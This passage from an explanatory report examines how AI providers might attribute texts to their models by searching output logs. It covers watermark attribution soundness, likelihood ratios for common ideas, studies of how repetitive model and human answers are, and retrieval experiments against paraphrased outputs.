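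Checking other works is better than using the score, because it measures how common the *combination* of words is. In *Tesserae*, Coffee and Koenig (2014) give the example of *guttur* (throat) and *corvus* (crow), which Catullus and Vergil each use together in a single line. The pair appears nowhere else in the project's Latin collection. Both poets also use *daps* (feast) and *mensa* (table) together, but so do five later works, so that pair is weaker evidence of a link between any two authors. For a log search, the equivalent check would use a large collection of human writing unrelated to the log.

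### When a provider may claim a string

Rarity can also be a condition for claiming a text at all. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, ask which strings a provider should be able to claim as its own. They start from a ledger, an idealised log that records every prompt and response. As the model produces each string, a selection rule determines whether it becomes attributable to the provider, based on the string, the prompt and the response so far.

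The main requirement, attribution soundness, is that a string fixed before the ledger exists must have a negligible chance of becoming attributable, even if someone who knows the string writes prompts designed to plant it. Anyone could list the common phrases of English in advance, so under a sound rule a provider could practically never claim one. Two providers running the same model would also share no attributable strings, except with negligible probability.

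Accepting every string in the ledger fails this test. A user can tell the model to copy a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page then appears in the ledger as model output. Rejecting every string passes, but is useless. Song and Shahabi's appendix gives a rule between these extremes, which accepts a string only if the model had a probability of at most 2^−α of producing it at that point. If *T* is the number of positions in the ledger where the string could end, then

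$$P(\text{a fixed string becomes attributable})\le T\cdot 2^{-\alpha}$$

The proof goes position by position. The rule rejects the string if it is probable at that position, and otherwise the model has at most a 2^−α chance of writing it there. Adding up these chances over all *T* positions gives the limit.

Song and Shahabi also prove that a sound rule must reject probable strings. If a rule accepts a string at the end of a response that the model gives with appreciable probability, anyone can plant the string by sending the same prompt. The relevant probability is conditional on the prompt. A page of *The Hobbit* is extremely improbable in general but almost certain after an instruction to copy it. Similarly, when a user has the model tidy up passage B, much of the reply is predictable and the provider has little claim to it, but a log without prompts would not show this.

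At 3 billion replies a day and an assumed 300 tokens a reply, a ledger gains 900 billion positions daily. With α at 40, the upper limit on the risk reaches 82% after one day, which is too high to offer any protection. With α at 60, it is below one in a million after a day and about one in 3,500 after a year. But if an essay contains 1,000 strings long enough to qualify, the limit for the whole essay after a year is 28% with α at 60 and less than one in three million with α at 80. The true risk may be much lower than these limits.

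The guarantee assumes that the string is independent of the ledger, but Song and Shahabi doubt that people can avoid all contact with model outputs. They define a stronger property, under which a string that is not attributable when someone writes it almost never becomes attributable later, even if the writer has seen earlier outputs. They prove that this property is achievable for a toy model that emits random bits, provided writers submit strings only at the ends of fixed-length blocks.

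Longer texts are usually less probable, but a long text can still be highly probable. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026), which studies how to trace a text to one of many watermark keys, gives an extreme example. A source either writes zeros forever or flips fair coins, with an even chance of each. A million zeros in a row then have a probability of one half, and no method can reliably trace a run of zeros, however long. A long list of standard sleep tips is also somewhat hard to trace because much of it is predictable.

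Song and Shahabi's theory covers exact strings and near copies. In their main example of a near copy, the two strings have equal length and differ in a limited number of positions. This allows for some substituted words, but inserting a single word near the start shifts everything after it, and a thorough paraphrase does not match position by position. The theory therefore supports a strict search for shared wording, but does not cover matches in meaning alone.

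### Rare wording does not make a rare idea

A model can express one idea in a huge number of ways. The probability that it produces the idea is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings:

$$P(\text{idea})=\sum_{w}P(w)$$

Suppose a model always recommends a regular bedtime when someone asks about sleep, and its answer has 30 places where it chooses among four equally likely words or phrases. There are 4³⁰, or 2⁶⁰, possible answers, each with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. Any of them would pass Song and Shahabi's rule with α at 60, even though they all contain the same idea.

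Logarithms separate the two kinds of rarity:

$$-\log_2 P(w)=-\log_2 P(\text{idea})-\log_2 P(w\mid\text{idea})$$

In this example, the idea contributes 0 bits and the wording contributes 60. If the nurse's newsletter reproduced one of these answers word for word, that would be excellent evidence of copying, even though the advice is common. If it gave the same advice in her own words, the 60 bits would be lost and the match would be no evidence of copying. If passage B's scheme has a one in a million chance of appearing in an answer, it contributes about 20 bits, which remain even after a careful paraphrase.

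An idea's rarity also depends on how specifically someone describes it. Many people have proposed sharing tools, fewer have proposed charging for each loan, and fewer still would lower a tool's fee as more neighbours borrow it. If a provider's software summarises passage B as "a neighbourhood tool library", it discards the detail that could suggest one text was derived from the other. A summary with too much detail can make any text look unique by including the writer's choice of examples or the order of the sentences.

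### Weighing an idea by two frequencies

Whether an idea points to AI depends on how often it appears in both AI answers and human writing. The likelihood ratio for a text that contains the idea is

$$\frac{P(\text{idea}\mid\text{AI})}{P(\text{idea}\mid\text{human})}$$

If an idea appears in 30% of AI answers and 30% of human answers to the same question, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the idea is no evidence of AI origin. If another idea appears in 30% of AI answers and 1% of human answers, the ratio is 30. When one essay in ten comes from AI, finding that second idea in an essay raises the probability of AI origin from 10% to 77%.

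The human answers must come from people comparable to the writer. Nurses recommend regular bedtimes more often than the public does, so a ratio based on the public's answers would overstate the evidence that a nurse's text came from an AI.

A word's weight in a search engine has a similar origin. Robertson shows that idf is a simplified form of an older weight,

$$\log\frac{p(1-q)}{(1-p)q}$$

where *p* is the share of relevant documents that contain the word and *q* is the share of irrelevant ones. This weight also allows for what a missing word implies. With *p* at 30% and *q* at 1%, the expression inside the logarithm is about 42 rather than 30, because the absence of the word is mild evidence the other way. A search engine seldom knows which documents are relevant, so it uses the same *p* for every word and estimates *q* from the whole collection. That is reasonable, since nearly every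 document in a large collection is irrelevant to a given query.

The shortcut of weighting ideas by their rarity in the collection fails when the collection is a log of AI outputs and the question is whether an AI wrote the text. The denominator of the ratio should then be the idea's frequency in human writing, but the log contains only its frequency in AI writing.

Rarity in the log helps answer the narrower question of which stored output a text came from. Suppose a writer who works from a particular output has a 90% chance of keeping each idea in it. The table applies this assumption to four pieces of sleep advice, with invented frequencies. In each of the last three columns, a number above 1 favours the first explanation in that column's heading.

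| Idea | In AI answers | In human answers | idf in the log | AI, not a human | This output, not another AI answer | This output, not an independent human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a regular bedtime | 30% | 30% | 1.7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Write your worries on a card | 30% | 1% | 1.7 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Wear a wool hat in bed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Move the dog out of the bedroom | 0.1% | 5% | 10 | 0.02 | 900 | 18 |

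The bedtime and the card are equally rare in the log, but only the card is evidence of AI. The dog has one of the highest weights in the log, although people mention it 50 times as often as the model does. A provider that treated rarity in the log as a sign of AI origin would count the dog heavily against a writer, when it should count in the writer's favor.

The wool hat is equally rare in both populations, so a mention of it does not favour AI authorship in general. If the text and a particular stored output both mention it, that is still strong evidence that the two are connected. As with the bedtime advice, however, that evidence is divided among all the matching candidates, and in a log with a million answers about sleep, about 1,000 mention the hat.

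### Ideas that travel together

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several ideas in a text, like multiplying their frequencies, is safe only if the ideas occur independently, both within AI answers and within human ones. For example, if five standard sleep tips each appear in 60% of AI answers and 30% of human ones, each has a ratio of 2, and multiplying gives 32. But if every writer who includes one tip includes all five, the full list also appears in 60% of AI answers and 30% of human ones, so the correct ratio is 2. If one essay in ten comes from AI, a ratio of 32 implies a 78% chance of AI origin, while the correct ratio implies 18%.

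The remedy is to calculate each new idea's ratio only among texts that already contain the earlier ideas. The first tip has a ratio of 2. In both populations, every text that contains it also contains the other four, so each of those has a ratio of 1.

Robertson and Zaragoza mention a weaker condition, due to the researcher William Cooper, under which multiplication still works. The ideas may go together as long as the association is equally strong in both groups. The sleep tips fail this test as well, because the full list is about 8 times as common among AI answers as independence would predict, and 123 times as common among human ones. The ratio of these factors, 16, is exactly the size of the exaggeration. Robertson and Zaragoza report that assuming independence works well for ranking documents, where such errors often leave the order intact, but an accusation also depends on the size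 of the number.

A combination of common expressions can also be much stronger evidence than any one of them. Coulthard describes the case of the Unabomber, who mailed bombs in the United States and wrote a 35,000-word manifesto. The FBI argued that the manifesto shared many words and phrases with documents from a suspect's cabin. A linguist working for the defence objected that anyone might use such expressions, and singled out twelve, including "moreover", "clearly" and "on the other hand". The FBI searched the internet and found about 3 million documents with at least one of the twelve. Only 69 had all twelve, and each was a copy of the manifesto.

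This is a good answer to the claim that ordinary expressions can never identify a writer, but it overstates how unusual the combination was. A 35,000-word text has far more room for twelve stock expressions than a typical web page. A fair comparison would use documents of similar length that also argue a case.

Pointwise mutual information measures how strongly two words or ideas are associated. It is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. The Tesserae Project uses it to find word pairs typical of Vergil, such as *pius Aeneas* ("dutiful Aeneas"), by comparing the values in Vergil with those in Latin epic as a whole. This comparison separates pairs that are closely linked only in one author's work from pairs that are linked everywhere, like the tips on a standard list. A provider could compare AI answers with human ones in the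 same way, to find combinations that are more closely linked in a model's answers than in people's.

Each detail in passage B might be equally common in AI and human proposals, so that none of them alone is evidence of AI. If the whole scheme appeared in one AI proposal in 1,000 and one human proposal in 100,000, the combination would still have a ratio of 100. To show that the human frequency is that low, a provider would need about 300,000 human proposals without a single instance of the scheme, by the rule of 3/*n*. With only 3,000 such proposals, it could conclude only that the human frequency is below one in 1,000, so the ratio might be as low as 1.

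## Measurements of how often models and people repeat the same ideas

An idea's likelihood ratio compares its frequency in AI answers with its frequency in human writing. Researchers have measured the frequency in AI answers much more often.

### How alike the answers of models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) started with 37,426 short English questions that people had asked GPT-4. About 26,000 were open-ended, meaning that many different answers would be acceptable. The researchers chose 100 open-ended questions and tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Each of the 25 answered every question 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of random variation. The researchers then used an OpenAI embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between answers.

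When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers paired at random from the whole collection, mostly to different questions, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising" in an advertisement for phone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the identical motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" for a self-help page. A customer of one company could therefore publish a slogan that is also stored in a rival's log. Song and Shahabi's rule would probably stop a provider from claiming the motto, since a string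 that two models both produce in a few dozen attempts is probably not very improbable.

### What a high similarity score shows

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the random pairs were too easy a comparison. A random pair might contain an introduction to an invented religion and a prediction of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any person or model that stays on topic will write answers more alike than that.

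They built a harder comparison from answers by 43 of the original models, pairing answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. To separate the ideas, they used an algorithm to group the answers to 50 questions by their embeddings. For 15 questions, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 100 answers per question and labelled the main idea of each answer.

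| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | almost none | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same question and same model, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61% |

In a log search, a high score may therefore mean only that two texts answer the same question. Suppose a teacher asks a class for a metaphor about time, and one pupil writes about a thief. If the log holds 1,000 answers to that question and none mentions a thief, between 200 and 320 of them could still score above 0.8. The number might be lower, because the estimate comes from pairs of model answers and a pupil writes differently. The number also depends heavily on the question. Across the 15 questions that Claude labelled,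 the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81.

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well the score separates pairs of answers that share an idea from pairs that don't. A pair that shares an idea scores higher than one that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two groups overlap so much that no threshold can separate them.

The repetition is still present in the reanalysis. Pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this convergence is real. Part of the gap may arise because the original figure covers pairs from a single model, while the different ideas came from a pool of many models. However, when each of 15 newer models answered repeatedly, the average similarity was 0.805, almost the same as in the original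 study.

Their most important objection is that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that do the same may be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three questions through crowdsourcing, but discarded them because they suspected a language model had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, partly filled this gap with answers that volunteers wrote for a public dataset. They compared about three human answers to each of 390 questions, in 13 languages, with answers from 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Using the same embedding model as the two earlier studies, they found an average similarity of 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.857 between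 repeated answers from one model.

Models therefore repeat one another more than people do, but people who answer the same question are also far more alike than random pairs. Similarity is 0.11 for answers to different questions. When the question is the same, it rises by about 0.55 for people and 0.64 for different models, so roughly 85% of the models' rise also appears among people. The comparison is rough because the studies did not use the same questions.

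The human sample is small, and the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, but length does not seem to explain the gap. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and compared the four-character sequences in each pair, without using embeddings, repeated answers from one model still shared about twice as large a proportion of their sequences as answers from different people. In Basque, answers from different models were less alike than answers from different people, and the models with the best command of a language tended to repeat themselves most. None of these three averages measures the similarity between a person's text and a model's, which is what a log search compares.

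### Counting ideas directly

Counting how many answers contain an idea avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers, or 80.5%. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares total more than 100% because some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave just one, 85.1% used a river.

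Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers to this prompt, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models, and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. This contradicts the two-cluster description and shows even more concentration on a single idea. But time was an unusually repetitive topic. In a smaller sample, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature.

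How strongly a river metaphor suggests AI writing still depends on how often human writers choose it. An AI frequency of 80% gives a likelihood ratio of 2 if 40% of people would choose a river, and 16 if only 5% would. Without a credible human sample, the metaphor could be weak or fairly strong evidence.

One-word answers from models can be compared with people's answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word replies to 96 short questions, such as "Name a tree". The plan was to ask each model each question eight times, and the analysis counts identical words after minor clean-up. An earlier version, begun in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 questions.

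In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of all replies. *Oak* made up 95% of replies for trees, and *hammer* made up 95% for tools. In the median category, the top answer made up 58% of replies, and the most common virtue, *honesty*, made up only 23%. *Oak* led equally often when models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit did not create the pattern for trees.

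Parikh compared model replies for 20 categories with examples that American undergraduates had listed in a study around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of model replies and 36% of people's first answers. For some individual answers, the table divides the model and human frequencies to give a likelihood ratio.

| Question and answer | Models | People | Likelihood ratio for AI |
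|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 95% | 31% | 3.1 |
| Occupation: doctor | 32% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Fruit: orange | 0.4% | 14% | 0.03 |
| Vegetable: tomato | 0.2% | 11% | 0.02 |
| Country: United States | 0.2% | 66% | 0.004 |

Even *oak*, one of the models' most predictable answers, is weak evidence of AI authorship. If one text in ten comes from AI, finding *oak* raises the probability to only about 25%. *Orange* is a real counterpart to the invented advice about moving the dog out of the bedroom. One student in seven gave it first, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers, so finding it is evidence against AI authorship. A rarity weight calculated from the log would still be about 8 bits, high enough to make *orange* look distinctive.

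The students listed several examples while each model gave one, and most students named their own country, so the groups differ in more than whether people or models wrote the answers. Parikh's results still suggest that models draw mainly on ideas people already have. In 14 categories with full human data, Parikh gave each model one vote for its most frequent answer, and 92% of the votes went to an answer at least one person had also given.

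An answer can also be rare in general writing but common in AI output. When asked only to "pick a word", the models chose *serendipity* 46% of the time, although 112 of the 122 words they produced are more common than *serendipity* in ordinary text. If people seldom choose it, the word is good evidence that a model made the choice. It would still be weak evidence for a particular stored output, since nearly half of the outputs contain it.

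### How often people repeat one another

How often people repeat the same ideas depends greatly on the task. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) studied 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from students working in parallel. Human raters judged which ideas were similar. Strict repetition was uncommon, even in a narrow field.

To estimate how many ideas remained undiscovered, Kornish and Ulrich borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish. If someone catches fish one at a time and returns each to the lake, frequent recaptures suggest a small population. With *T* equally likely ideas in a field, the expected number of different ideas among *n* suggestions is

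$$u(n)=T\left(1-e^{-n/T}\right)$$

The estimated number of different ideas, *T*, was about 1,000 in the narrowest field and more than 2,000 in the broader ones. If *T* is 1,000 and all ideas are equally likely, a class that makes 300 suggestions should produce about 259 different ideas and 41 repeats. Two randomly chosen suggestions would match only once in 1,000 times. But a log with 100,000 suggestions in the same field would contain about 100 copies of a typical idea, so an idea that seems original in a classroom can be common in a log. Real ideas are not equally likely, so popular ones would have more copies and obscure ones fewer.

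These totals depend on what counts as the same idea. Kornish and Ulrich acknowledge that changing a detail can always make a new idea, and they group highly similar ideas together. By that standard, most tool libraries might count as one idea, even if they charge different fees.

Arguments on a familiar topic repeat much more. In a test described in *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), researchers wrote short summaries of the likely arguments on debate topics without first reading what people had said. About seven summaries for each side of a topic covered 72.5% of the actual arguments. If seven points divide that 72.5% equally, two people arguing the same side will make the same point about 7.5% of the time, and more often if the division is uneven. A log of 1,000 such arguments would then contain, on average, at least 75 that make the same point as a given person's argument. Standard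 school essays are therefore closer to passage A than to passage B.

In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) analysed 3,047 ideas from a creativity test in which 109 people suggested unusual uses for a shoe, button, key, pencil or tyre. About 7% of all the ideas, and 12% of those for the shoe, repeated someone's exact wording. In a separate test, 95 people wrote 659 slogans for a smartphone, only nine of which were exact repeats. These figures do not include ideas that two people worded differently.

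For the unusual uses, Azad and Baten also grouped answers by concept, so that rewordings of one use counted together. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers had different concepts by the chance that two people's answers did. The ratio was 0.715 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the chance for people cannot exceed 100%, the chance for Claude was at most 71.5%. Two of its answers therefore shared a concept at least 28% of the time. The same reasoning gives at least 13% for GPT-5.4 and 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models repeated concepts more often than people did.

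Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that models' ideas were less diverse than people's. The estimate was imprecise, since the upper end of its 95% interval was nearly four times the lower end.

People who use a chatbot can end up with the same ideas as its other users. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a study by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of toys people had invented from a brick and a fan. Among participants who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* adds that all the ideas from the human-only group were unique, while several ChatGPT users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". That name would be persuasive evidence of ChatGPT use, but it would match several people's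 conversations. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Axios' *Study* (2025), so its percentages may not hold for current models.

### Repetition when prompts vary

Most of these experiments give a model the same short prompt many times. Real users add their own circumstances and preferences, which should make a real log more varied. Azad and Baten tested this effect by asking models to answer as people with 32 different personality profiles. On their similarity-based measure, the diversity of GPT-5.4's slogans rose from 18% of the human level to 93%, but the diversity of its ideas for unusual uses stayed at about half the human level.

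When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for metaphors, asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude could classify. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger result, in which combining two prompting strategies, one of which had the model reason step by step, produced more diverse ideas than people did.

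Asking for originality can produce its own common answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the replies were durian and 34% were rambutan. A user who received one of these might reasonably think it distinctive, even if thousands of others had received it too. Measuring repetition in a log therefore requires a sample of real conversations, including the prompts.

### How many copies of passage A a log might hold

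The bedtime advice in passage A needs an estimate of this kind. OpenAI lists practical guidance among the leading uses of ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues classified 23.5% of the open-ended questions they collected as requests for help with developing a skill, which is about 16% of the 37,426 questions they started with. This is only a rough figure for the share of practical advice, because the category is a stand-in and the sample covers short English questions to an older model.

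The estimate below starts from the 2025 rate of 3 billion messages a day and assumes one reply to each. The middle column uses the 16% figure. Every other percentage or fraction is an assumption, with low and high values to show how much the estimate depends on it. A reply counts as a copy if it recommends both a regular bedtime and avoiding screens before sleep, in any wording.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
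|---|---|---|---|
| Replies a day | 3 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Share that give practical advice | 5% | 16% | 30% |
| Share of that advice about poor sleep | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Share of sleep advice with both tips | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Copies a day | 1,500 | 120,000 | 2.25 million |
| Copies after 30 days | 45,000 | 3.6 million | 67.5 million |

In the middle case, ChatGPT writes a new copy about every 0.7 seconds. The earlier illustration of one reply in a million, or 3,000 copies a day, is near the low end. The high estimate is 1,500 times the low one, but even at the low estimate the log would contain the nurse's advice many times.

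Not every copy would match her newsletter. A reply that lists ten sleep tips may score well below one that gives only her two, and if her newsletter were longer, a reply would also have to match its other content. If only one copy in 100 were close enough, there would still be 450 matches after a month under the low estimate and 36,000 under the middle one.

A provider could replace most of these assumptions with counts from a random sample of its log. In the middle case, one reply in 25,000 contains both tips, so a sample of a million replies should include about 40. That sample would probably be too small for passage B, which might not appear at all. The provider could instead search the whole log for tool libraries and check which ones have a fee that falls as more neighbours borrow. This would give the scheme's frequency in AI answers, but not in human proposals.

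## Controlled experiments with stores of model outputs

Counting the copies of an idea in a log shows only how many stored outputs could match a text. Measuring how often a search would report a match requires a store of outputs, reworded copies of some of them, and human texts that derive from none of them. Krishna and colleagues assembled all three for their 2023 proof of concept. Their largest stores held 15 million outputs each, and no test on a larger store seems to have appeared since.

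### The first test

The main test used 3,000 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things like why almost all boats are white. The models GPT2-XL, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5 each answered every question. DIPPER, the team's paraphraser, then rewrote the answers. Its heaviest setting changed roughly 60% of the words and reordered the content. For human texts, the researchers took the longest answer a person had posted to each question.

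For each store and search method, they set the threshold so that 1% of the human answers, about 30, exceeded it. They then counted how many rewritten outputs exceeded it. This is a demanding comparison because every human answer addresses the same question as at least one stored output. Human texts on random subjects would have scored lower and made the search look better.

The table shows the share of the heaviest rewrites that the search caught. P-SP is the embedding, which compares meanings, and BM25 is the word-based method. Both caught every unaltered copy in all three stores.

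| Store | Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 outputs from the same model | P-SP | 87.7% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| | BM25 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| 9,000 outputs from all three models | P-SP | 75.4% | 76.4% | 84.6% |
| | BM25 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| 3,000 from the same model plus 43,000 ChatGPT responses | P-SP | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.9% |
| | BM25 | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% |

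### Rival answers do more harm than a larger store

The store of 9,000 holds three answers to each question instead of one. For GPT2-XL, these 6,000 extra entries cut meaning-based detection by 12.3 percentage points. The 43,000 ChatGPT responses, which cover all kinds of subjects, cut it by only 2.9 points, although there were seven times as many.

The cause must be the threshold. Adding entries to a store can never lower a text's highest cosine similarity, so every rewritten output scored at least as high against the larger store. But the human answers also had closer matches among the rival outputs, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to keep flagging only 1% of those answers. A provider that kept the same threshold would have caught at least as many copies as before, but would also have flagged more people who had copied nothing.

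Detection of GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed, which suggests that they were already close enough to the human answers to require a high threshold, and that the two weaker models' answers added little. If so, crowding gets worse as models write more like people, even if the store stays the same size.

The effect was larger in a second test, which Krishna and colleagues report in an appendix. Each model continued a two-sentence extract from Wikipedia, and the human text was the article's own next passage. BM25 caught 98.0% of the most heavily rewritten GPT2-XL outputs when the store held 3,000 outputs and 78.7% when it held 9,000. For GPT-3.5, it caught 37.4% at both store sizes.

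Krishna and colleagues do not explain that last figure, which is by far the worst BM25 result for full-length rewrites in their experiments. A plausible explanation is that some of GPT-3.5's continuations were so close to the real articles that a few dozen human texts scored high enough to raise the threshold. That would also explain why detection of GPT2-XL's rewrites fell so far after GPT-3.5's outputs were added to the store. The store's size cannot be the reason, since the smaller store held only 3,000 outputs.

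### Plain word overlap makes the decision

The search used BM25, which gives rarer words more weight, to find the closest stored output. But it used plain F1 overlap, which counts *the* as heavily as *neighbours*, to decide whether to flag the text.

In the two invented examples, a coincidental match scores higher than a real copy. Passage A, the nurse's bedtime advice, has an F1 overlap of 0.28 with the stored reply about bedtimes and phones. Passage B, about the tool library with sliding fees, shares five words with its faithful paraphrase about drills and ladders (*and*, *each*, *for*, *have* and *it*). The two texts have 28 and 25 words, so their overlap is 10/53, or 0.19. Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also flag Passage A.

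Restoring the rarity weights would not fix this example, because the paraphrase replaced the rare words as well. It should help with lighter rewriting. In one sample from Krishna and colleagues' paper, DIPPER heavily reworded an account of a plane crash but kept the aircraft's name, *Hunyani*, the time of the crash, 17:14, and the Civil Aviation Authority of Zimbabwe. Encyclopedia articles contain many names and numbers that survive a rewrite, while sleep advice contains almost none. The Wikipedia tests may therefore overstate how well a word-based search would trace rewritten advice.

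The F1 overlap also falls when the two texts differ in length. If the nurse had copied passage A word for word from a chatbot's 190-word reply, the overlap would be 20/200, or 0.10. This protects people who write a short piece on a common subject from false attribution, but it hides the copying when someone takes two sentences from a long answer.

### From 1 million to 15 million outputs

For a larger test, Krishna and colleagues reused text from an earlier project, in which the language model T5-XXL had continued passages from books and Wikipedia. They searched up to 15 million outputs of each type, leaving out any shorter than 50 tokens, and had DIPPER rewrite 2,000 of them. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia.

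They call these drops slight, which is fair for books, but the share of Wikipedia rewrites that escaped detection nearly doubled, from 10.0% to 19.6%. If detection kept falling by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the store's size, the search would catch about 63% of Wikipedia rewrites in a store of 2 billion outputs and 50% in a store of 90 billion. For books, the figures would be about 95% and 94%. The trend may not continue this way, but the gap between the two kinds of text shows that how well a search works depends on more than the size of the store.

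Those projections assume that the provider keeps raising its threshold to hold the false positive rate at 1%. Suppose instead that it keeps the threshold that flagged 1% of human texts at 15 million outputs. Two billion outputs, roughly the planning figure of Krishna and colleagues for a year, is about 133 times as many, so if the entries were independent, the chance-match formula would give

$$1-0.99^{133}\approx 74\%$$

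At 90 billion, or 30 days' output at ChatGPT's 2025 rate, the formula predicts that the search would flag practically every human text.

The real rate would probably be below 74% if the new entries resembled the old ones, because some human texts are much easier to match than others. Suppose that 2% of human texts are generic and each has a 40% chance of a false match in a store of 15 million outputs, while the other 98% each have a 0.2% chance. The overall rate is still 1%. With 2 billion outputs, the search would flag all the generic texts and 23% of the rest, or 25% of all human texts. Krishna and colleagues do not say which human texts made up their 1%, so their results do not show what share of the false matches came from generic texts.

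A real log would also differ from the test store in ways that raise the rate of false attribution. The test store held T5-XXL's continuations of passages from many different documents, whereas chatbot users often ask the same things. When a teacher sets an essay question, some of the class may put it to a chatbot. The work of any pupil who answers unaided would then be compared with several stored answers to the same question, which is what worsened the results in the test with rival answers.

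### How long a text has to be

Krishna and colleagues also varied the length of the query text, searching a store of 2 million outputs with BM25. With 20-token queries, the search caught fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases. Detection rose quickly with length and began to level off at 50 tokens, or roughly 40 English words. A short human text can easily share most of its words with some stored output, so keeping the false positive rate at 1% requires a threshold that few short paraphrases reach.

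By this measure, both invented passages are too short as printed, because passage A has 10 words and passage B has 28. Krishna and colleagues add that detection may be impossible for tasks with few acceptable answers, such as translating one sentence. This warning seems to apply to longer texts on common subjects as well, though they do not say so.

Copying only part of an output made detection harder. In another test with 2 million outputs, the search detected 86% to 95% of unaltered excerpts and mixtures of excerpts, but only 56% to 73% after DIPPER reworded them.

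In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues independently tested the same BM25 method on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. It matched or outperformed watermarking on paraphrases by DIPPER and GPT-3.5. When only 10% or 25% of a text came from the stored output, watermarking did better, and retrieval could get worse as the text grew longer. The copied words made up a smaller share of the whole, so the overall similarity fell.

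This test provides little evidence about common ideas, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues filled the store only with the outputs under test. It does show a trade-off in checking long essays. A provider could find a copied paragraph by searching one paragraph at a time, but each query would be shorter and the essay would have many more chances of a false match.

### Four replies to the worry about crowding

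The experiments allow at least a partial test of the four reasons that Krishna and colleagues gave for optimism about crowding.

The length experiment supports the argument that longer texts diverge more, but only up to about 50 tokens, after which detection improves much more slowly. The models' forum answers were about 300 tokens long, yet two rival answers per question still cut meaning-based detection of GPT2-XL's rewrites by 12 points.

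They also expect a person's points on a popular topic to be scattered across many outputs, but that depends on how many answers are stored. If an essay makes five points, and 30% of stored answers make each point independently of the others, about 0.24% of answers make all five. With three stored answers, as in the experiment, the chance that at least one makes all five is under 1%. With a million, about 2,400 would make all five.

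The forum test supports their claim that word overlap screens out texts that agree only in meaning. Rival answers lowered BM25's score by only 2.6 points for GPT2-XL, compared with 12.3 for P-SP. On Wikipedia, however, BM25 lost 19.3 points and P-SP 18.3, so BM25 was no better protected against rival texts there, although it still caught more rewrites overall.

Their last point, that the search always finds unaltered text, is true at any scale but doesn't address false matches. They also point out that Google searches more than 100 billion pages, which shows that a huge search can be fast. But web search is an easier task, because any good page on bedtime advice will do for someone looking it up. A search of a log must also detect when none of the similar texts is the source.

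To address this problem, Krishna and colleagues propose training the embedding for the task. The training would reward high scores for an output and its paraphrase, and low scores for an output and a human's continuation of the same prompt. They did not test this, and no training could separate a paraphrase from an independent text that says exactly the same thing.

### Whether the search finds the right output

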